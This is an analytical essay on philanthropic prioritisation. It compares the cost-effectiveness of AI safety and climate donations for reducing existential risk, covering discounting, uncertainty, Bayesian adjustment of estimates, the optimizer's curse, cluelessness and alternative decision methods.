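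On his assumptions, safety research that doesn't slow AI down becomes 35 times as valuable, because each death it prevents saves 1,400 years of life instead of 40. Slowing AI down looks much worse. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI would have saved nearly all of them, a one-year delay has to remove roughly 76 basis points of extinction risk to break even. A donor who counts only basis points would count the risk that a campaign for delay removes but ignore those deaths.

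### Caring less about later harm

Some people discount future harm simply because it is in the future, apart from the chance that humanity won't be around by then. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an AI catastrophe 15 years from now counts for 64% of its full weight and a climate catastrophe 100 years from now counts for 5%, so the timing alone favors AI safety by a factor of about 12.

But discounting also removes most of the value of the future. At 3%, an endless series of identical years is worth only about 33 of them. A study quoted by a commenter on Lewis's post found that discounting at 1% to 5% cuts the benefit of reducing existential risk by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A donor who discounts at 3% will find AI safety tens or hundreds of times more cost-effective than climate, which is closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Longtermists consider such discounting unfair to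 people born later. Its defenders can answer that everyone favours their own generation to some extent, as parents favour their own children.

### The worst off, and the people who did the damage

Giving priority to people who are badly off favors climate donations, since most temperature-related deaths happen in poorer countries. It roughly triples Bressler's social cost of carbon, but climate's gain relative to AI safety is probably less than threefold, because an extinction would kill the poor as well. It also gives future people less weight if they turn out to be richer than us, and the case for AI safety depends on future people much more than the case for climate does.

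Giving more weight to the worst off may weaken the case for building AI slowly. Bostrom finds that it shortens the best waiting time in his models. People who are already old or gravely ill have the most to lose from a delay.

Duties of justice are harder to fit into the conversion. On one view of these duties, a person who has helped to warm the planet owes something to the people harmed by the warming, just as a driver who hits a cyclist owes the cyclist. The driver can't settle the debt by giving the money to a better cause, however many more lives it would save there. Thorstad lists belief in such reparative duties among the views on which present obligations can take precedence over helping the far future.

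This favors climate donations, but only up to the size of the debt. The world emits about 5 tonnes of CO2 per person each year. An average emitter could avert that amount for about $5 a year through a fund that achieves $1 per tonne. Compensating the victims would cost about $2,000 a year, using Bressler's social cost of $380 per tonne when every life has the same value. Rich people emit more, so they owe more. After paying, the donor can spend the rest of their charitable budget on whatever does the most good. Someone who made money by building risky AI systems might owe a similar debt to everyone exposed to the risk.

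### Declining to convert

A donor who rejects a common unit because of these judgments still has to decide where to give. The usual argument is that this decision sets an exchange rate between the causes anyway, without anyone examining it.

Suppose a foundation splits $10 million equally between a climate fund that averts emissions at $1 per tonne and AI safety work that reduces extinction risk at $100 million per basis point. It averts 5 million tonnes and removes 0.05 basis points. If it is indifferent about where the last dollar goes, it values averting 100 million tonnes as much as removing one basis point. On Grilo's figures, averting that many tonnes prevents about 22,600 temperature deaths and removes about 1/37,000 of a basis point of extinction risk. The foundation is therefore treating those deaths as about equal to the 820,000 expected deaths from one basis point of extinction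 risk, a factor of 36. It may have good reasons, such as distrust of the AI estimate or special concern for the poor, but if nobody did the calculation, probably nobody checked whether those reasons justify so large a factor.

The reply works well against someone who says the conversion is too arbitrary to attempt, because their own choice is at least as arbitrary. It works less well against some other reasons for not converting. A foundation that gives everything to climate reveals only that it values 100 million tonnes more than one basis point, which is consistent with an unlimited range of rates. A foundation that splits its money because its donors restricted half of it reveals nothing about its values. And a person who pays for their own emissions because they owe it to the victims isn't trading tonnes against basis points at all, just as someone who repays a loan isn't judging the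 bank to be the best charity.

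## Can estimates this uncertain guide a choice between the two?

If the cost per tonne, the climate risk and the AI safety price were each wrong by a factor of ten in AI safety's favour, its lead of 37,000 to 1 would shrink, but it would still be 37 times as cost-effective as climate. Two such errors would reverse the lead of about 40 to 1 in Coefficient Giving dollars. A donor therefore needs some idea of how wrong these numbers are likely to be.

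### Which inputs are the most uncertain?

The table ranks four inputs by the width of their 90% ranges. Three of the ranges come from *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*. The fourth is Sempere's range for the AI safety field, which the table treats as a 90% range.

| Input | 90% range | Top divided by bottom | Standard deviation of the natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
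| Tonnes averted per dollar | 0.252 to 3,970 | 16,000 | 2.94 |
| AI safety price per basis point | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 700 | 1.99 |
| Existential risk from climate change | 0.146 to 2.48 basis points | 17 | 0.86 |
| Emissions, 2020 to 2100 | 2.85 to 4.83 trillion tonnes | 1.7 | 0.16 |

A log-scale standard deviation of 1 means that a typical error is a factor of 2.7 in either direction, and a standard deviation of 3 means a factor of 20. When independent inputs are multiplied, the squares of their standard deviations add up, so the climate price has a standard deviation of about 3.1, and the cost per tonne accounts for 92% of the variance. Learning the exact cost per tonne would narrow the range for the climate price from 24,000-fold to 18-fold, while learning the exact existential risk from climate change would narrow it only to 16,000-fold.

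This order depends on whose ranges we use. Rethink Priorities' range of $0.50 to $3.50 per tonne is only sevenfold, and using it would make climate risk the most uncertain input on the climate side. Climate risk would also look more uncertain if its range covered both Ord's and Halstead's estimates. Emissions are the least uncertain input whichever ranges we use.

### Probably cheaper, but better on average?

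As an illustration, suppose the median price per basis point is $160 billion for climate, as in Grilo's results, and $1 billion for AI safety, which is ten times the central guess. Suppose also that the log-scale standard deviation is 3.1 for climate and 2.8 for AI safety. For AI safety, this gives a 90% range of $10 million to $100 billion.

The median prices differ by a factor of 160, or 5.08 on the natural log scale. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two log prices has a standard deviation of √(3.1² + 2.8²), or 4.18. The gap between the medians is therefore 1.21 standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 89% that AI safety is cheaper. With the central guess of $100 million, the probability is 96%.

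But a donor who maximises expected value needs the mean yield, and the mean of a lognormal distribution depends heavily on its width. The next table keeps both medians fixed and changes only the widths.

| Climate standard deviation | AI standard deviation | Chance that AI is cheaper | Climate, mean basis points per $1 billion | AI, mean basis points per $1 billion | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
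| 3.1 | 2.8 | 89% | 0.76 | 50 | AI, 66 times |
| 3.1 | 0 | 95% | 0.76 | 1 | AI, 1.3 times |
| 4.0 | 2.8 | 85% | 19 | 50 | AI, 2.7 times |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 87% | 19 | 7.4 | Climate, 2.5 times |
| 4.5 | 2.8 | 83% | 156 | 50 | Climate, 3.1 times |

In the last row, AI safety has an 83% probability of being cheaper, but climate has the higher expected yield. In the second row, learning that AI safety costs exactly $1 billion per basis point cuts its lead from 66 times to 1.3 times, even though that cost was already the median.

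These reversals come from outcomes nobody has observed. In the first row, half of climate's expected yield comes from the luckiest 1 in 1,000 outcomes, where removing a basis point of risk costs less than $11 million. Half of AI's comes from the luckiest 1 in 400, where removing a basis point costs less than $400,000. At that price, $400 million would remove all 1,000 basis points of AI risk that Ord estimates, and the field has already spent about twice that, based on the midpoints of Sempere's ranges.

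One remedy is to cap the yields, because $1 billion can't remove more risk than exists. Ord's estimates of total risk give caps of 10 basis points for climate and 1,000 for AI. With these caps, AI safety leads by a factor of about 95 in the first row and 30 in the last, so the reversal disappears. A small grant could still have an extraordinary yield, but a donor can't assume that $1 billion would keep producing risk reductions at that rate.

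### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to using estimates this way. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. He describes a beer-rating site that accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66 stars. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

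Karnofsky thinks donors should treat charities the same way. They have some idea of how much good a donation usually does, called a prior, and a rough calculation should move them only a little from it. Otherwise they have no reason to prefer good evidence to a wild guess, and a charity has no reason to publish details that might lower its estimate.

Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves on the log scale, then

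adjusted log price = w × (log of the estimate) + (1 − w) × (log of the prior median)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + estimate variance)

To apply this to both causes, we need a prior. Suppose that, before seeing any calculation, a donor expects an ambitious project in either field to remove one basis point for $100 billion. The less sure the donor is, the larger the prior's standard deviation and the more weight the estimate gets.

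| Prior standard deviation | Weight on climate estimate | Weight on AI estimate | Adjusted climate price | Adjusted AI price | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 11% | $105 billion | $59 billion | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 29% | 34% | $115 billion | $21 billion | 5.4 times |
| 4 | 62% | 67% | $134 billion | $4.5 billion | About 30 times |
| No adjustment | 100% | 100% | $160 billion | $1 billion | 160 times |

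The adjustment removes most of the gap between the two estimates but doesn't change which is higher. It also shrinks the tails of the distributions. With a prior standard deviation of 2, climate's mean yield is about four times its median, down from 122 times, so comparing the two causes by their means gives nearly the same ratio as comparing them by their medians.

More precise evidence can make climate donations look less cost-effective. At a cost of $1 per tonne and with Rethink Priorities' narrower range, the climate estimate is $3.7 trillion and gets a weight of about 78%. The adjusted price is then $1.7 trillion, about 80 times the $21 billion for AI.

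The prior is the weak point, because nobody can look up the right reference class. If the donor groups AI safety with untested attempts to influence unprecedented events, and sets its prior at $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, AI safety's adjusted price rises to $97 billion, close to climate's $115 billion. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much this choice matters for a charity that treats parasitic worms. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved put the charity in the top 5%. The prior cost was then $260 per life if most such charities differed by a factor of ten, and $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

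The shape of the prior also affects the result. On an ordinary scale, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Karnofsky shows that a claim of X with an error as large as X has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the larger claim counts for less. On the log scale with a fixed weight of one third, a claim 1,000 times larger still counts for ten times as much. In his comments, Toby Ord accepted the need for adjustment but denied that the right distribution in such extreme cases is normal or lognormal. A sceptic and an enthusiast could use the same formula and still disagree about the shape of the prior.

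Karnofsky doubts that donors can usually make the adjustment with a formula, and prefers intuition and several unrelated lines of argument. Donors also risk adjusting twice, because an expert like Ackva who gives a range from personal judgment has probably already considered how often such projects succeed. Amodei likewise thought that explicit numbers can inform a decision but are "rarely decisive". In 2011 he doubted that he would ever face a practical choice between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity, since most of the proposed threats were distant or poorly understood.

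### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds another error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option should turn out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. In their example, quoted on the forum reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

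If ten AI safety projects all really cost $1 billion per basis point, and we estimate each with the log-scale error of 2.8 from our illustration, the best-looking one will typically appear to cost about $13 million per basis point. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the valuation too optimistic but doesn't mean the choice was bad. In this example, the donor would expect too much from the chosen project, but none of the other nine would have been better.

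A donor who picks the project with the lowest estimated cost can choose wrongly when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose ten well-studied projects each really cost $1 billion per basis point, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 in natural-log units. Ten speculative projects each cost $5 billion, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The best of the first group will typically appear to cost $215 million and the best of the second $67 million, so the donor picks the speculative project and pays five times as much per basis point as necessary.

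This is a fair worry about AI safety, which effective altruists came to favour after comparing many causes, but selection explains a small lead more easily than a large one. With errors of 2.8, and no option really better than climate, the winner among about seven options would typically show a false lead of 40. A foundation could realistically consider that many causes. A typical false lead of 37,000 would require choosing from several thousand options.

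A donor who compares funding opportunities without writing down numbers still faces uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that the worst climate outcomes might outweigh everything else in the calculation. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) starts from the fact that we don't know the climate system's exact structure. If a quantity follows a bell curve but we have to estimate the curve's width from limited data, we should treat extreme values as more likely than we would if we knew the width. More data thins these "fat tails" but doesn't remove them.

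The result then depends on whether disasters get rarer faster than they get worse. People value each remaining dollar more as they get poorer, so each further halving of the world's income might do four times as much harm as the one before. If each halving is a third as likely as the one before, it adds 4/3 as much expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each is only a fifth as likely, the additions shrink and the total is finite. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. Where it holds, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give a usable answer.

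William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only in limited circumstances, since it requires both fat tails and strong risk aversion. He didn't claim to know how fat the tails are. In a passage quoted by the blog The Old Canard (2014), he wrote that data often provide little or no information about how probable extreme outcomes are. Later tests haven't settled the matter. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found no support for the theorem in two of three models, but the third supported it at low discount rates, and their meta-analysis could not reject it. Donors who care equally about later generations tend to use low discount rates, so they can't simply ignore the theorem.

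His theorem matters less when the unit is existential risk. A fat tail can raise the probability of catastrophe, but not above 100%, so estimates in basis points stay finite. When the unit is money, the theorem could give a tonne of emissions an unlimited cost, but AI has the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* argues in a footnote that uncertainty about the model is also a reason to worry more about AI and pandemics. That uncertainty may well be smaller for climate, because researchers have put far more work into modelling the climate than into modelling an AI catastrophe. If both expected losses are infinite, their ratio has no meaning, and the donor has to cap the losses or use another method.

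### What if the sign is wrong?

The illustration assumes that both donations reduce existential risk. If that assumption is wrong, even a very large lead in estimated cost-effectiveness doesn't guarantee that the leading donation is better. Earlier sections described how AI safety spending might do harm, but climate donations might too.

In a comment on his own analysis, Grilo wrote that more warming might be good because it would reduce the food shocks from disasters that block sunlight. After a nuclear war, for example, soot from burning cities could cool the planet and ruin harvests, but a warmer world would have further to cool before crops failed. He has since dropped the premises of this argument, but how it could work can be illustrated with invented numbers. If such disasters carry 10 basis points of existential risk and warming lowers that by a tenth, the benefit cancels the 1 basis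 point that Grilo attributes to climate change. If warming lowers it by a fifth, averting emissions increases existential risk overall.

It can be hard to tell whether even the ordinary effects of warming are harmful or beneficial on balance. According to 80,000 Hours, cold now kills about nine times as many people as heat, and warming so far has reduced total deaths from heat and cold. One reanalysis of a well-known economic model of warming produced a 95% range from an 84% loss of GDP to a 359% gain. 80,000 Hours also cites Brian Tomasik, who favours cutting emissions but thinks climate change is about as likely to reduce wild animal suffering as to increase it over the next few centuries.

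Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, an act could have many remote effects, but we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so they cancel out. Driving to work, for example, might change who meets whom and eventually cause a war, or prevent one. In the complex form, there are specific arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Warming and nuclear winter fit the complex form, as does the question of whether AI safety research speeds up AI.

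Some philosophers think that a reasonable person in this position should hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose the donor will commit only to a 40% to 80% chance that averting a tonne lowers existential risk, and a 45% to 90% chance that an AI safety grant does. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, each donation is good on some of these probabilities and bad on others, so neither is clearly better. The 37,000-fold lead doesn't settle the choice, because it multiplies the possible harm from AI safety work as well as the benefit.

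A donor willing to name a best guess gets a different answer. If the guess is that an AI safety donation has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit falls to 2% of the central estimate. That is still about 740 times the full central estimate for climate. A donor who finds this absurd may have a good reason to distrust best guesses, but would also have to distrust them when choosing climate.

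### Why put numbers on it anyway?

Explicit models help people find the belief they disagree about, as Clare argued in defending Rethink Priorities' climate study. To favour climate donations for reducing existential risk, someone would have to believe something like all four favourable assumptions described earlier, or that AI safety work hardly reduces risk. Critics can then argue about those beliefs, as Ackva did about emissions in the 22nd century.

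People also judge large ratios poorly by intuition. In reply to Karnofsky, a commenter called Jonah S. argued that the true value of different charities may vary by many orders of magnitude, and that unquantified judgments often miss such differences. Few people can intuitively grasp the difference between $100 million and $100 billion per basis point, even though it should decide where the money goes.

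But donors who can calculate a range don't have to act on its mean. Nick Laing, commenting on Stein's post, thought climate giving made sense only for a certain kind of donor, since the world could reach net zero by 2040 or never. He didn't "find much solace and meaning in error bars that wide". His complaint applies at least as strongly to AI safety, where donors have no equivalent of measured emissions to track their progress.

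### Deciding without a single exchange rate

A threshold is the simplest alternative, because a donor compares each price with a fixed limit instead of working out a ratio. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends funding projects eagerly below about $5.4 million per basis point and rejecting them above about $3 billion. In the illustration, AI safety has a 65% chance of costing less than the upper limit, and climate a 10% chance. At $1 per tonne, climate costs more than 1,000 times the upper limit, so a donor concerned only with existential risk can reject it without estimating the price of AI safety.

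The same method works for lives. AI safety and climate break even at about $8 billion per basis point, so the donor only has to judge whether AI safety costs less than that. The illustration gives a 77% chance that it does.

Sempere also recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers, policy engagement or mentoring, adjusted for quality, which donors can sometimes measure. A fellowship that trains AI safety researchers could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, and see which group did more useful work afterwards. A climate charity could check whether its campaigns changed laws. This would help a donor choose between two fellowships or two campaigns, but comparing a fellowship with a campaign would still require an exchange rate between their outputs.

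Pairwise value judgments are one way to put different results on a common scale. Several people estimate how much more valuable one result is than another, and an evaluator fits their answers to a single scale. If someone values a climate law at ten good papers and a paper at three fellowships, the law should be worth 30 fellowships. If they say five when asked directly, their answers are inconsistent and they can reconsider them. Sempere finds this method feasible but slow and rather opaque. He is more dismissive of scoring rubrics, because a project that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as good. On a scale of one to five, no project can score more than five times as high as another, even if it is thousands of times as good.

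A large foundation can instead divide its money between worldviews, which Coefficient Giving calls worldview diversification. It sets aside separate budgets for sets of values and assumptions that it considers plausible, and spends each budget on whatever looks best under that worldview. One budget might aim to improve lives in the near term, and another to reduce global catastrophic risks. Under the first, climate donations would be compared with malaria nets, and Rethink Priorities' basic estimate of 800x for climate is a little short of the 1,000x bar. Under the second, they would be compared with AI safety donations, which look far more cost-effective.

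Separate budgets prevent one very uncertain estimate from determining where all the money goes. They suit a large funder especially well, because its first $100 million in a field usually achieves more than its tenth $100 million. A donor with $1,000 doesn't run into diminishing returns, so splitting the money helps less. Deciding the size of each budget still requires a version of the exchange rate between the two causes.

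Rethink Priorities has modelled several kinds of risk aversion, which can favour opposite choices. One kind is reluctance to spend money that will probably achieve nothing, and a simple way to represent it is to square the probability of success before multiplying by the benefit. At $100 million per basis point, a $1 million donation to AI safety has a one in a million chance of saving 8.2 billion people. That is 8,200 expected lives, but squaring the probability reduces it to 0.0082. Suppose $1 million for climate has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. That is 100 expected lives, which squaring reduces to 10, so the climate donation goes from 82 times worse than the AI safety donation to about 1,200 times better.

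When donations are compared only by how much they reduce existential risk, the same attitude makes climate donations look worse. Their chance of preventing a catastrophe is 37,000 times smaller than that of AI safety donations, and squaring both chances makes it more than a billion times smaller.

Another kind of risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival and the donor squares that probability, a small increase in the chance of survival is worth 1.8 times as much as it would be without squaring. Existential risk work therefore gains value relative to preventing ordinary deaths, but the ratio between two existential risk projects stays the same because both gain by the same factor.

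Rethink Priorities built a tool for handling moral uncertainty that works like a parliament. The user gives seats to different moral views and picks a rule for turning their preferences into a budget. For example, a user might seat 50 delegates who care mostly about the long-term future, 30 who care only about people alive today, and 20 who think rich emitters owe a debt to the victims of climate change. On the central figures, the first two groups both prefer AI safety, so a majority vote gives it everything. If each group instead controls money in proportion to its seats, climate gets 20%. Under bargaining, the delegates who care about the climate debt might accept less than 20% in return for spending it on the victims they are most concerned about. People who agree on every probability and every seat can still disagree about which rule to use.
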